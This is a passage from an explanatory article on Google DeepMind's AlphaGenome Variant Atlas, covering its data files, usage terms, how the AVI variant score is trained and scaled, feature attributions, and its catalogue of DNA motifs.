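| Which SNVs in a gene probably affect splicing? | Splicing file (20.6 GB) |
| What kind of evidence accounts for a high AVI score? | Attribution file (283.9 GB) |
| Which tissue and which gene does an SNV affect, and does activity rise or fall? | Molecular predictions, one variant or region at a time |
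| What do the full tracks look like for each allele? | Live run of the model |
| What does a newly discovered indel do, or two variants together? | Live run of the model |

A researcher would often use several of these in turn. Suppose a child with an unexplained heart condition carries an SNV with an AVI score of 32, in the top 0.1%. The attribution file shows that most of the score comes from gene expression. The molecular predictions then show whether the gene concerned is active in the heart and whether the variant raises or lowers its activity. If the prediction fits the illness, the researcher can run the model to see the full tracks and decide which laboratory experiment to do.

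The small files work well for narrowing down a long list of variants, but they can be misleading when the tissue matters most. A variant with a strong effect in one rare cell type may have a similar AVI score to one with moderate effects everywhere. Only the molecular predictions can distinguish the two, and the downloads don't include those predictions.

### The Atlas and AlphaGenome 2

The Atlas scores come from the first AlphaGenome model, but Google DeepMind now recommends AlphaGenome 2 for new analyses. If a researcher looks up a variant in the Atlas and then examines it with AlphaGenome 2, the results may disagree simply because the models differ. To see the tracks behind an Atlas score, the researcher has to select the older model, which Google DeepMind still provides.

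The newer model, AlphaGenome 2, has a much smaller collection of precomputed scores. In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues report scores for 7 million common variants across hundreds of human cell types, along with a map of which enhancers act on which genes. Seven million is less than 0.1% of the number of SNVs in the Atlas, and the collection leaves out the rare variants that doctors most often struggle to interpret.

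The new model's design probably explains much of the difference. The first AlphaGenome makes predictions for all its tissues and cell types in one run. AlphaGenome 2 makes each prediction for one condition, such as a particular cell type, that the user chooses. If each of 300 conditions needed a separate run, covering every SNV would take 2.7 trillion runs instead of 9 billion. Google DeepMind expects its maps of the genome to improve as its models do, but has not announced a date for an Atlas based on AlphaGenome 2.

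### Who may use it, and for what

The Atlas is free for non-commercial research. According to Google DeepMind's FAQ, the terms prohibit using Atlas scores to train machine learning models or make clinical decisions. The ban on training applies to academics as well as companies. A university group may use AVI scores to filter variants in a diabetes study, but it may not train a new variant score on them, even one it plans to give away.

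Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025), which cover the downloadable version of the original model, restrict the model and its output to non-commercial work by, or on behalf of, non-commercial organisations such as universities and research institutes. A scientist at a drug company therefore doesn't qualify, even for basic research with no product in view. The Atlas has separate terms, so this definition of non-commercial use may not apply to it.

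Companies need a commercial licence. At the launch in September, Google DeepMind said the Atlas would "soon" be available for commercial use through Google Cloud. Its late-November FAQ directed commercial users to Model Garden, Google Cloud's catalogue of AI models, or to an email address, but gave no date or price for commercial use of the Atlas. Model Garden already offered the original AlphaGenome model in September. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌DeepMind推出AlphaGenome 2* (2026), non-commercial researchers could use AlphaGenome 2 through the API from the start, while commercial research was limited to a small preview.

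Even Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that also belongs to Alphabet, will need a commercial licence to access the Atlas, Kohli told reporters. He didn't say what the licence would cost or what its conditions would be. By contrast, anyone can use the structures in the AlphaFold Database, including for commercial work.

The restriction on clinical use applies to hospitals as well as companies. Google DeepMind states that AlphaGenome "has not been validated for, and is not approved for, any clinical use". A hospital's research team may use the Atlas to choose which variant to test in the laboratory, but its doctors may not base a diagnosis or treatment on the score. The rule is less clear when a research finding is used in the clinic. According to Kahn, Cheng and colleagues describe the Atlas as a research tool that can form only part of the evidence for a diagnosis, which allows it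 some role. Under the terms, it is safest to use the prediction to plan the experiment and have specialists classify the variant from the experiment's result.

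## How the AVI score is calculated

The Atlas also ranks every variant with a single number, the AVI score, because nobody could read 27,000 predictions for each of a patient's four or five million variants. The score comes from a second model, far smaller than AlphaGenome, which combines AlphaGenome's predictions with evidence about proteins and evidence from other species. Cheng and colleagues trained it to tell rare variants from more common ones, reasoning that harmful variants tend to stay rare. Switzerland Omics describes the design in detail.

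### The 18 inputs

| Input | Number | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome features | 10 | Predicted change in DNase-seq, ATAC-seq, transcription factor ChIP-seq, histone ChIP-seq, CAGE, PRO-cap, RNA-seq, polyadenylation, splicing and contact maps |
| AlphaMissense score | 1 | Likely harm from swapping one amino acid for another |
| Protein-disruption flags | 3 | Whether the variant creates a stop codon or shifts the reading frame, removes the start codon, or removes the stop codon |
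| Conservation measures | 2 | How little the position has changed during mammal evolution |
| Indel flags | 2 | Whether the variant is an insertion, and whether it is a deletion |

AlphaMissense scores only variants that swap one amino acid for another, so it has no score for a variant that cuts a protein short. The three protein flags fill this gap. They come from Ensembl's Variant Effect Predictor, a standard program that checks variants against known genes. For example, a variant can change the codon TGG, which codes for the amino acid tryptophan, into TGA, which means "stop". The cell then stops building the protein at that point, and the first flag changes from 0 to 1.

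The conservation measures come from two alignments, in which researchers lined up matching stretches of DNA from different mammals, using 470 genomes in one and 241 in the other. If a letter is the same in almost all of them, changes there were probably harmful and died out. PhastCons, the measure based on 470 genomes, estimates how likely a position is to lie in a conserved stretch, so it also depends on the neighbouring letters.

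Conservation is measured at each position, so all three SNVs at a position have the same conservation values. Only the other inputs can show that changing an A to a G does more damage than changing it to a C. Conservation is also a poor guide to DNA that gained its function recently. Many human enhancers have no working counterpart in mice, and these two inputs do little to identify a variant that breaks one of them.

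For an SNV in non-coding DNA, the AlphaMissense score, the protein flags and the indel flags add nothing. The ranking of about 98% of the Atlas therefore depends on the ten AlphaGenome features and the two conservation measures. Google DeepMind introduced AVI as a combination of AlphaGenome and AlphaMissense, but conservation also affects AVI's results, so they don't test AlphaGenome alone. Switzerland Omics points out that a success for AVI doesn't necessarily validate any particular AlphaGenome prediction.

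None of the inputs identifies the gene, so a new stop codon sets the same flag in one of our hundreds of smell receptor genes as in a gene needed to survive childhood. The conservation measures may still separate the two cases, but the model has no direct information on how essential the gene is.

### From thousands of tracks to ten features

Merging the Atlas's three splicing scores into one reduces its twelve difference scores to ten, which matches the list of AlphaGenome features. Each feature must then summarise a whole modality, such as all 667 human RNA tracks.

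The merged splicing score uses the largest value of each splicing score across all genes and tissues, so it keeps an effect that occurs in only one tissue. For example, if a variant has an expression score of 1 in one RNA track and 0 in the other 666, the largest value is 1 but the average is only 0.0015, which would be hard to distinguish from the small errors of the other tracks. The same reasoning applies to the other nine modalities.

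However, a maximum over many tracks is more likely to pick up a chance error, and it doesn't show where the effect occurs. *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents for interpreting SNVs, gives the example of rs6983267, a common variant on chromosome 8 linked to colorectal cancer. The largest predicted change for this variant was 0.107 in the Atlas tracks for the DNA-binding protein RAD21 and 0.206 in those for SP1, another DNA-binding protein. A researcher can compare these two values in the molecular predictions, but the AVI score is the same whichever protein the researcher cares about. The ARGUS agents therefore don't use the score in their decisions.

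The features probably also leave out the direction of a change. One part of the AVI model can only give its inputs weights of zero or more, so a large fall in gene expression could raise the score only if the feature records the size of the fall without the minus sign. A variant that halves a gene's activity and one that doubles it would then have similar feature values, although their effects on a patient could be very different.

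### Rarity as a substitute for harm

To train the model, Cheng and colleagues needed a large set of labelled variants. They used version 4.1 of gnomAD, which covers both coding and non-coding DNA, rather than clinical classifications, because specialists have classified relatively few non-coding variants and often rely on the same evidence that goes into a score. They labelled a variant "proxy impactful" if its filtering allele frequency was below 0.1%, and "proxy neutral" if it was between 0.1% and 99.9%.

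The filtering allele frequency is a cautious estimate of how common a variant is, allowing for chance in who was sampled. It is roughly the lowest true frequency that fits the observed count, at 95% confidence. If one of 1,000 sampled chromosomes carries a variant, the plain frequency is 0.1%, but the filtering frequency is only about 0.005% because a single observation is weak evidence. If 100 of 100,000 carry it, the filtering frequency rises to about 0.084%, though the plain frequency is still 0.1%.

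gnomAD calculates this figure separately for several ancestry groups, and the team used the highest one. A variant that is almost absent in Europe but reliably common in East Asia therefore counts as neutral. This makes sense, because a variant that many people carry in one part of the world is unlikely to cause severe disease elsewhere.

The upper limit of 99.9% removes positions where the reference genome has the rare letter and the "variant" is the letter that almost everyone carries.

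Switzerland Omics welcomes the decision not to train on clinical labels but calls the 0.1% threshold somewhat arbitrary, since selection acts on a continuous scale. The threshold gives variants at 0.11% and 40% the same label, but gives a variant at 0.09% the opposite one.

### Matching variants by their neighbours

Some DNA changes are more common among people because the mutations that produce them happen more often. The best-known case is a C followed by a G. Cells often attach a small chemical group to this C, which makes it prone to turn into a T. This mutation arises roughly ten times as often as a typical one. Because it arises separately in many families, it is also more likely to pass the 0.1% threshold, whether or not it is harmful.

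A model trained on the raw data could exploit this. Its 18 inputs don't include the neighbouring letters, but some are correlated with them. For example, promoters contain unusually many C's followed by G's, and they also have open chromatin and high CAGE signals. The model might then learn that changes in promoters tend to be neutral, when the pattern actually comes from the mutation rate.

Cheng and colleagues therefore balanced the two classes within each of 96 contexts, where a context is the letter change plus the letter on each side of it. One letter can replace another in 12 ways, but an A-to-C change on one strand is a T-to-G change on the other, so only six are distinct. Each neighboring letter can be any of four, which gives 6 × 4 × 4 = 96.

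For example, a fast-mutating context might contain 900 rare and 100 more common variants, and a slow one 970 rare and 30 more common ones. Someone who knew only the context could then guess better than chance which variants are more common. The team would remove this advantage by keeping 100 of each class from the first context and 30 of each from the second. For insertions and deletions of up to ten letters, the team balanced the classes by length instead.

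Matching on three letters removes the largest differences in mutation rate, but the rate also depends on letters further away and varies between regions of a chromosome. If the 18 inputs reflect these remaining differences, the AVI score may still partly measure how easily a position mutates.

### How well rarity tracks harm

Most rare variants are harmless, so these labels are mostly wrong. A model can still learn from them, as a made-up example shows.

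Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 proxy-impactful (rare) variants are harmful, compared with 50 of 10,000 proxy-neutral ones. Nine out of ten "impactful" labels are misleading. Suppose also that the model's inputs perfectly separate harmful variants from harmless ones. Of the 1,050 harmful variants, 1,000 are rare (95%), compared with 9,000 of the 18,950 harmless ones (47%). A model that learns to predict rarity will therefore score the harmful variants higher, even though its training labels don't identify which variants are harmful.

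This works as long as the misleading labels are spread roughly at random. It works less well when whole classes of harmful variants fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

Recessive diseases such as Tay-Sachs, which require two faulty copies of a gene, are one such class. At an allele frequency of 0.1%, only about one faulty copy in 1,000 is in a person who has two. Even if the disease always kills in childhood, selection removes about 0.1% of the copies in each generation, and random changes in the variant's frequency can easily outweigh that. The most common cause of cystic fibrosis, a deletion of three letters, is on more than 1% of chromosomes in people of northern European ancestry. Under the team's rule, both this deletion and the sickle cell variant count as proxy neutral.

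Diseases of old age also have little effect on how common a variant is. The *APOE* ε4 allele, the best-known genetic risk factor for common Alzheimer's disease, is on roughly one chromosome in seven, so it too falls in the neutral class. So does rs6983267, because both of its alleles are common.

Frequency also doesn't measure the size of a molecular effect. In many adults of European descent, a single-letter change in an enhancer keeps the lactase gene active after childhood, which lets them digest milk. The change has a strong effect on the gene, but it was useful to dairy farmers and became common. The AVI model's training data included such variants, which count as neutral even though they alter a gene considerably.

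Another problem is that most gnomAD participants have European ancestry. A variant that is common only in a population with few participants can look rare in the database, so the model may learn from some ordinary variants as if they were harmful.

Because of these problems, AVI is best suited to variants that cause severe disease early in life, even in people with only one copy. Strong selection keeps nearly all such variants below a frequency of 0.1%. For recessive and late-onset disease, a low AVI score is weaker evidence that a variant is harmless.

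Kayaalp, Çil, Conil and colleagues trained a family of models called FuncVEP on laboratory measurements of what variants do instead of frequency labels, according to Geno'X's *Missense variant interpretation* (2026), a summary of their August paper in *Nature Genetics*. They argue that models trained on clinical outcomes or population patterns give circular results because they don't learn from direct measures of function. FuncVEP outperformed 48 existing predictors. It raised accuracy from 78.8% to 84.6% on functional benchmarks but only from 90.1% to 92.4% on clinical ones.

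That is good evidence for using laboratory labels where they exist. But FuncVEP covers only variants that swap one amino acid for another, which laboratories have measured in large numbers for many proteins. They have measured non-coding variants in far fewer regions, and each measurement applies mainly to the cell type in the experiment. Frequency labels are noisier, but they exist for variants across the genome and reflect the effect on the whole person, which experiments on cells can't capture.

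### The formula

The raw AVI score is the sum of three parts:

raw score = global score + variant-specific score + indel offset

The global score is a weighted sum of the 16 biological inputs, plus a constant. The weights are the same for every variant in the genome.

The variant-specific score is also a weighted sum of the same 16 inputs plus a constant, but a small neural network, the encoder, calculates new weights for each variant. The encoder takes in all 18 inputs, including the two indel flags. It is a hypernetwork, meaning a network that produces weights for another model.

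The indel offset raises or lowers the score of insertions and deletions by an amount learned in training. For an SNV, both indel flags are 0, so only the first two parts affect its score.

The variant-specific weights let the model adjust how much each input counts depending on the other inputs. For example, a large splicing change can add a different amount to the score in a conserved exon than in a stretch of DNA that varies freely between species. With fixed weights alone, it would add the same amount in both.

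An invented model with two inputs, splicing and conservation, shows the effect. Its fixed weights are 0.3 for splicing and 0.4 for conservation, with a constant of −1. The variant-specific part has a constant of 0.1 and always weights conservation at 0.4, but it weights splicing at 0.9 at conserved positions and 0.4 elsewhere.

| Splicing | Conservation | Global score | Variant-specific score | Raw score |
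|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0 | 1.8 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

For a variant with a splicing value of 2, conservation adds 1.8, raising the total from 0.5 to 2.3. The conservation input itself adds 0.8, and the other 1.0 comes from the higher weight on splicing. For a variant with no effect on splicing, conservation adds only 0.8.

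The encoder has two layers of either 16 or 32 units, which gives the whole AVI model roughly 900 or 2,200 adjustable numbers, compared with 450 million in AlphaGenome. The small size is useful when so many labels are misleading, because a large model could memorise individual variants instead of learning general patterns. The team also switched off 40% of the units at random in each training step, a standard technique called dropout, so that the model couldn't depend too heavily on any one of them.

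During training, a function called the sigmoid converts the raw score into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−raw score))

A raw score of 0 gives 0.5, and a raw score of 2.3 gives 0.91. The training program treats this number as the predicted probability that the variant belongs to the proxy-impactful class. The penalty for each prediction, called cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. At 0.91, the penalty is about 0.1 if the variant is rare and 2.4 if it is not. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty over the training variants.

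### Averaging six models

The published score combines six models of this kind, which Cheng and colleagues selected from many versions trained with different settings and different samples of the data. The six differ in encoder size, in the function that keeps the variant-specific weights non-negative, and in how they limit the variant-specific constant.

Each of the six models calculates a raw score for a variant, and the average is the variant's raw AVI score. For example, scores of 2.3, 1.9, 2.6, 2.2, 2.0 and 2.8 would give a raw AVI score of 2.3. As with AlphaGenome's 64 teachers, averaging partly cancels out the models' errors. These six models are small enough to run for every variant, so the team didn't need to distil them into one.

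The team averaged the raw scores and dropped the sigmoid, which squeezes high values together. It would turn raw scores of 6 and 8 into 0.998 and 0.9997. The raw scores keep such variants clearly apart, which matters because researchers mostly care about the top of the ranking.

### From the raw score to a rank

Few people could make sense of a raw score of 2.3 on its own, because it depends on the model's internal scale. The Atlas therefore also gives a scaled score, which shows where the variant ranks among all possible SNVs:

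scaled score = −10 × log₁₀(share of SNVs that score at least as high)

For a variant in the top 1%, the share is 0.01, its logarithm is −2, and the scaled score is 20.

| Scaled AVI score | Share of SNVs at or above it | Number of SNVs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 4.5 billion |
| 10 | 10% | 900 million |
| 20 | 1% | 90 million |
| 30 | 0.1% | 9 million |
| 40 | 0.01% | 900,000 |

Each 3-point increase in the score roughly halves the number of variants that score at least that high. The lowest-scoring 90% of all SNVs fall between 0 and 10, so most of the scale covers the top 10%. An SNV with a score of 32 is among the top 5.7 million or so.

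The ranking covers all possible SNVs, most of which gnomAD has never recorded. A random sample of 4.5 million of them would include about 4,500 that score 30 or more. A patient with 4.5 million variants should have far fewer with scores that high, because most of the variants in any one person are common, and the AVI model learned to give common variants low scores.

Researchers need to check whether an AVI score is raw or scaled. *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* reports an AVI score of 0.570 for rs6983267 and describes the predicted impact as high, which the number alone doesn't support. If 0.570 is the scaled score, the impact is low, since about 88% of all SNVs score at least as high. If it is the raw score, the sigmoid converts it to 0.64, which is only slightly on the impactful side, and the variant's rank depends on how the other 9 billion variants scored.

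### Why neither score is a probability of disease

A scaled AVI score of 30 gives only a variant's rank. It doesn't mean that the variant has a 99.9% chance of causing disease. The score is easy to misread this way because its scale comes from Phred, a 1990s program that estimated errors in DNA sequencing. In Phred's output, 30 meant a 1 in 1,000 chance that a letter was wrong.

A score of 30 or more means that a variant ranks in the top 0.1%, but any set of variants has a top 0.1%, even if all of them are harmless. The chance that a high-scoring variant causes disease depends on how many variants do so overall. If one million of the 9 billion SNVs caused a serious disease, a perfect ranking would place all of them among the 9 million that score 30 or more, but the other 8 million would not cause a serious disease.

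The raw score is closer to a probability. After the sigmoid, it estimates how likely a variant is to be rare in a training set that the team had balanced so that half the variants were rare. In gnomAD, the great majority of recorded variants are rare, so a value of 0.64 is too low as an estimate of the chance that a recorded variant is rare. The score also doesn't directly measure the chance of illness.

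Unlike AVI, AlphaMissense (one of AVI's inputs) produces scores that resemble probabilities. Its developers rescaled its raw output to run from 0 to 1, using a statistical model fitted to ClinVar. According to EMBL-EBI's *Understanding pathogenicity scores from AlphaMissense*, a score of 0.8 suggests that 8 out of 10 variants with that score are likely to be pathogenic. Researchers could calibrate AVI in a similar way, but they would probably need separate calibrations for different kinds of variants, because pathogenic variants are much more common among changes to amino acids than deep inside introns.

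Even a calibrated score would apply only to variants in general. Whether a variant caused a particular patient's illness also depends on three things that none of the 18 inputs covers: whether the disease requires two faulty copies of the gene, whether the gene is related to the patient's symptoms, and how many carriers of the variant ever become ill.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

The feature attributions show how much each of the 18 inputs contributed to a variant's score. The team calculated them with SHAP, which is based on a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Each member receives the average amount they add by joining, across all the orders in which the group could have formed.

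In the invented two-input model above, for example, the baseline is the raw score when both inputs are 0, which is −0.9. The variant has a splicing value of 2, a conservation value of 1 and a raw score of 2.3, so the difference to divide between the two inputs is 3.2 points.

- If splicing comes first, it raises the score from −0.9 to 0.5, which is 1.4 points. Conservation then raises it to 2.3, which is 1.8 points.
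- If conservation comes first, it raises the score from −0.9 to −0.1, which is 0.8 points. Splicing then raises it to 2.3, which is 2.4 points.

The average is 1.9 points for splicing and 1.3 for conservation. Adding these to the baseline gives the score again (−0.9 + 1.9 + 1.3 = 2.3). Splicing accounts for 1.9 of the 3.2 points added to the baseline, or 59%.

With 18 inputs, there are 262,144 combinations to consider for each variant, so programs often estimate the averages from a smaller number. Attributions can be negative. A variant at a position that differs widely between mammals might lose points for conservation while gaining them for gene expression. In a classifier like this one, the attributions normally add up to the raw score. They can't add up to the scaled score in the same way, because that score depends on how the variant ranks against all the others.

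The attributions can help a researcher decide what to examine next, but they describe how the AVI model calculates a score, which can differ from what happens in a cell.

An attribution can be misleading if the input behind it is wrong. For example, if AlphaGenome wrongly predicts that a variant destroys a splice site, the attribution will correctly show that splicing accounts for most of the score, even though the cell still splices the RNA as usual.

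Inputs that contain much the same information also share credit. DNase-seq and ATAC-seq both measure open chromatin, so a variant that closes an enhancer might get 0.5 points from each. If the team had left out ATAC-seq, DNase-seq might have received nearly the whole point, even though the variant's effect in the cell would be the same. It is therefore often better to add up the contributions of related inputs before comparing them with others. Google DeepMind groups the contributions into broader categories such as chromatin accessibility.

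The weights also reflect what the model learned about rarity. A chromatin change that rarely keeps variants from becoming common will contribute little to the score, even if the change is large in the cell. A variant with a small chromatin attribution may therefore still change the chromatin.

Conservation is the hardest input to interpret. When it accounts for most of a score, the researcher learns that mammals have kept the letter for tens of millions of years, but not what the letter does. The letter may belong to an enhancer that is active for a few days in the embryo, in cells that no laboratory has measured. AlphaGenome has no track for such cells, so it might predict no effect.

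## The catalogue of recurring DNA motifs

A feature attribution can show that transcription factor binding accounts for most of a variant's AVI score, but not which factor is involved. The Atlas's catalogue of more than 2,500 motifs and their locations helps narrow down the possible factors. If a variant falls inside a mapped motif, researchers have a first idea of what the variant might disrupt.

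Google DeepMind calls the motifs "de novo", meaning that the team found them in the model's predictions rather than starting from a list of known binding sites. Biologists had done this before on a smaller scale. The Stowers Institute's *Explainable AI for decoding genome biology* (2021) describes BPNet, a neural network that researchers trained on precise measurements of where transcription factors bind. They then worked out which sequences its predictions depended on. Julia Zeitlinger's laboratory at Stowers, in Kansas City, did much of the work, and the first author was Žiga Avsec, who now leads genomics at Google DeepMind.

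### A contribution for each letter

Google DeepMind built the catalogue from the same in silico mutagenesis that produced the variant scores. For each track, the Atlas has three scores at every position, one for each alternative letter. If all three changes lower the prediction, the reference letter must have been raising it. Averaging the three scores and reversing the sign gives the reference letter's contribution.

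Take the invented sequence CTAGATAACT. It contains GATA, the core of a binding site for a family of transcription factors that are important in blood. Suppose that changing the G to A, C or T gives accessibility scores of −1.0, −1.3 and −1.3 in a blood cell. The average is −1.2, so the G contributes 1.2. The same calculation for the other letters, again with invented scores, might give these results:

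| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | C | T | A | G | A | T | A | A | C | T |
| Contribution | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The six letters at positions 3 to 8 contribute 5.5 in total, and the other four contribute almost nothing. The small negative value at position 10 means that the T there slightly lowers the prediction.

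Contributions depend on the track as well as the sequence. The same ten letters might contribute nothing to accessibility in a neuron that lacks the factors that bind GATA.

Changing one letter at a time can also hide a motif that has a backup copy. Suppose an enhancer has two identical binding sites, and the model predicts a signal of 10 with both, 9.5 with one and 2 with neither. Breaking either site lowers the signal by only 0.5, so the letters in both get low contributions, even though the two sites together account for 8 of the 10 units.

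### From contributions to motifs

The next step is to find seqlets, the stretches of DNA where contributions are high. *Detecting and Clustering Seqlets with Modisco*, a tutorial from the biotechnology company Genentech, explains the usual steps with TF-MoDISco, a widely used program. The program slides a small window along the sequence, adds up the contributions inside it, and keeps windows whose total is too high to be likely by chance. In the invented example, a six-letter window would reach its highest total, 5.5, at AGATAA.

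A scan of many regions yields many seqlets, and the program groups similar ones. To compare two seqlets, it slides one along the other to find the best fit, and it also tries the sequence of the opposite strand. Suppose it finds AGATAA, TGATAA, AGATAG and TTATCT. The last looks different, but it reads AGATAA on the opposite strand, so all four belong together.

The program then lines up the members of each group and averages the contributions of each letter at each position. In this group, the first letter is A three times and T once. If the three A's contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 and the T contributes 0.4, the motif's first position gets 1.6/4 = 0.4 for A and 0.4/4 = 0.1 for T. The next four positions are GATA in every member. The finished motif is a table of these averages rather than a fixed sequence, so the letters at the edges can vary somewhat, but the middle must be GATA.

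Researchers often search for motifs in each cell type separately and then merge the results. For an earlier collection, Kundaje, Farh and Greenleaf (2025) ran TF-MoDISco on each of the 189 cell types that they had good models for, then combined similar patterns into one compendium. AlphaGenome uses a single model for its tissues and cell types, which makes their contributions easier to compare.

The number of motifs in such a catalogue depends partly on how similar two patterns must be before researchers merge them. Under a strict rule, AGATAA and TGATAA would count as two motifs rather than one. Humans have about 1,600 transcription factors, many of which share nearly the same binding sequence, so the Atlas's 2,500 motifs can't correspond one to one with factors. Some are probably versions of the same site, or pairs of sites that often occur side by side. Others may be unrelated to transcription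 factors, because AlphaGenome also predicts splicing and polyadenylation, which depend on their own short sequences.

### Finding each occurrence

To map a motif, a program searches the genome for matching sequences, but matching the letters alone would produce far too many results. In random DNA with equal numbers of the four letters, AGATAA would occur about once every 4,096 letters on each strand, or roughly 1.5 million times in a genome the size of ours. In any one cell type, transcription factors bind only a small fraction of the sequences that match their motifs, mostly because the rest lie in closed chromatin or lack a partner protein nearby.

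The program can use contributions to remove many of these chance matches. For example, it can leave out an AGATAA if changing its letters has no predicted effect. The resulting map shows where AlphaGenome's predictions depend on the motif, which is more informative than a map of where the letters occur.

The map also helps researchers interpret individual variants. In the invented sequence, a change from G to A at position 4 breaks the core of the motif and has an accessibility score of −1.0. A change from A to T at position 3 turns AGATAA into TGATAA, which still fits the motif. Its score might be only −0.1, while changes to C and G at the same position score −0.7 each. These three scores average −0.5, which gives the contribution of 0.5 in the table. A researcher therefore needs the score of the exact variant as well as the motif it falls in.

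The catalogue maps motifs in the reference genome, so it can't include a motif that a variant creates. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* describes one such motif, a MYB site created by an insertion near *TAL1*. To find it, a researcher would have to repeat the in silico mutagenesis on the altered sequence.

### Factors that open DNA and factors that switch genes on

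Google DeepMind also labelled the motifs by cell type as activating transcription, repressing it or changing how accessible the DNA is. These labels are possible because AlphaGenome predicts both open chromatin and gene activity from the same sequence, so a motif can contribute separately to each prediction.

| Contribution to open chromatin | Contribution to gene activity | Role this would suggest |
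|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Opens the DNA and activates the gene |
| Positive | Near zero | Opens the DNA only |
| Near zero | Negative | Represses the gene but leaves the DNA accessible |
| Negative | Negative | Closes the DNA and represses the gene |

Zeitlinger and her Stowers colleague Melanie Weilert used the motif maps to separate transcription factors that only affect DNA accessibility from those that can also turn genes on or off, according to Google DeepMind. Kahn reports that they also identified repressors that leave DNA accessible but still stop a gene from switching on.

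At a site bound by one of these repressors, the chromatin is open but the gene is off, even though biologists often treat open chromatin in a cell type as a sign that the DNA is active there. A variant that breaks the site could raise the gene's activity with little change in accessibility, so a researcher who checked only the accessibility scores would probably miss it. If the variant is known to lie in a repressor's motif, that is a reason to check gene expression too.

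The sorting is based on AlphaGenome's predictions, which could be wrong about a factor's role. A laboratory could check a role directly by removing the factor from cells and measuring both accessibility and transcription. The Stowers Institute (2026) says its researchers gave biological advice and feedback during the Atlas's development, and Google DeepMind lists both Zeitlinger and Weilert as contributors, so they weren't outside reviewers.

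Labels for closely related cell types warrant particular caution. Gayoso and colleagues write that existing sequence-to-function models "poorly distinguish related cell states", which was one of their reasons for building AlphaGenome 2. A label that marks a motif as active in blood but not in the liver is therefore more reliable than one that marks it as active in only one of two similar types of immune cell.

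### Testing predicted sites with ChIP-nexus

Cheng and colleagues checked some of the predicted sites in the laboratory with ChIP-nexus, a method that Zeitlinger's group introduced in 2015. It shows where a transcription factor binds to DNA, with nearly single-letter precision.

The first steps are the same as in ChIP-seq, the older method behind many of AlphaGenome's training tracks. Researchers fix proteins to the DNA in cells with formaldehyde, break the DNA into pieces, and use an antibody to pull out the pieces attached to one factor. In ChIP-seq, they then sequence these pieces. A piece is typically a few hundred letters long and the factor covers perhaps ten of them, so the factor's exact position is uncertain.

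ChIP-nexus adds an enzyme that digests each DNA strand from one end and stops when it reaches the factor fixed to the DNA. Because the two strands run in opposite directions, the enzyme stops on opposite sides of the factor on the two strands. When researchers sequence many pieces and count the stopping points, they see the factor's footprint, a pair of sharp peaks with the factor between them.

The team ran the experiment on three transcription factors. If the motif map is right, footprints should appear at the mapped positions, and only in cell types where the model predicts that the motif matters. According to Switzerland Omics, the team found footprints at predicted motif sites, including effects specific to one cell type.

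The comparison with ChIP-nexus tests more than whether AlphaGenome can reproduce its training data. The model's binding tracks are too coarse to show exactly which letters a transcription factor covers. The motif positions come instead from the predicted effects of changing single letters, and ChIP-nexus measures binding at nearly the same level of detail.

Three of about 1,600 transcription factors is a very small sample, and those easiest to study in the laboratory tend to have good antibodies and clear motifs. A footprint at a predicted site also does not show which sites the model missed. To judge the whole map, researchers would need to know how many predicted sites have no footprint and how many footprints lie outside predicted sites.

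### How far a predicted motif can be trusted

Zeitlinger told reporters that mapping thousands of such sites without the Atlas "would not have been possible" because the experiments are so laborious. According to Kahn, she added that four decades of this work have validated only a tiny share of the motifs the model predicts. She was probably referring to individual sites rather than the 2,500 patterns, since biologists already know the preferred sequences of most human transcription factors. The map is useful because so few sites have been tested, but this also means that nobody has checked the great majority of its entries. Some of these are in enhancers, where AlphaGenome is less reliable.

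A predicted motif is good evidence that AlphaGenome relies on a sequence, usually because a protein binds there. But the model can also learn biases from the experiments that produced its training data. For example, the enzymes that laboratories use to find open chromatin cut some sequences more readily than others, and a model trained on the results may treat an easily cut sequence as a feature of the genome. In August 2026 the Stowers Institute announced PISA, a method from Zeitlinger's laboratory for visualising what a model has learned from each DNA letter. The researchers used it to separate experimental bias from biological signal and then trained a more focused model. That model revealed previously hidden sequence features linked to the positions of nucleosomes, the spools of protein that DNA winds around.

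Even when a protein does bind, the motif may not show which protein it is. Humans have six GATA factors, which recognise almost the same sequence. GATA1 is essential for making red blood cells, while GATA4 helps to form the heart. A researcher who finds a GATA motif needs to know which of the six the cell contains, and may need a ChIP experiment to find out which one binds there.

Transcription factors bind at many sites whose loss makes no measurable difference, so binding doesn't prove that a site affects a gene. The most direct test is to edit the motif in living cells of the right type and measure the gene's activity before and after. The catalogue can help a laboratory choose which sites to edit and predict whether the gene's activity will rise or fall.

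## Earlier catalogues of precomputed variant scores

Geneticists could look up a score for every possible SNV more than ten years before the Atlas. CADD (Combined Annotation Dependent Depletion) went online in October 2013. According to *Evidence for Evolutionary and Nonevolutionary Forces* (2014), its score files covered all 8.6 billion SNVs possible in the reference genome of the time. As Switzerland Omics points out, adding stored predictions to a list of variants and then sorting the list is an old routine. The Atlas mainly stores predicted changes in particular molecular measurements in particular cell types, whereas most older catalogues have one number per variant, and several cover only one kind of variant.

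### CADD and its rank scale

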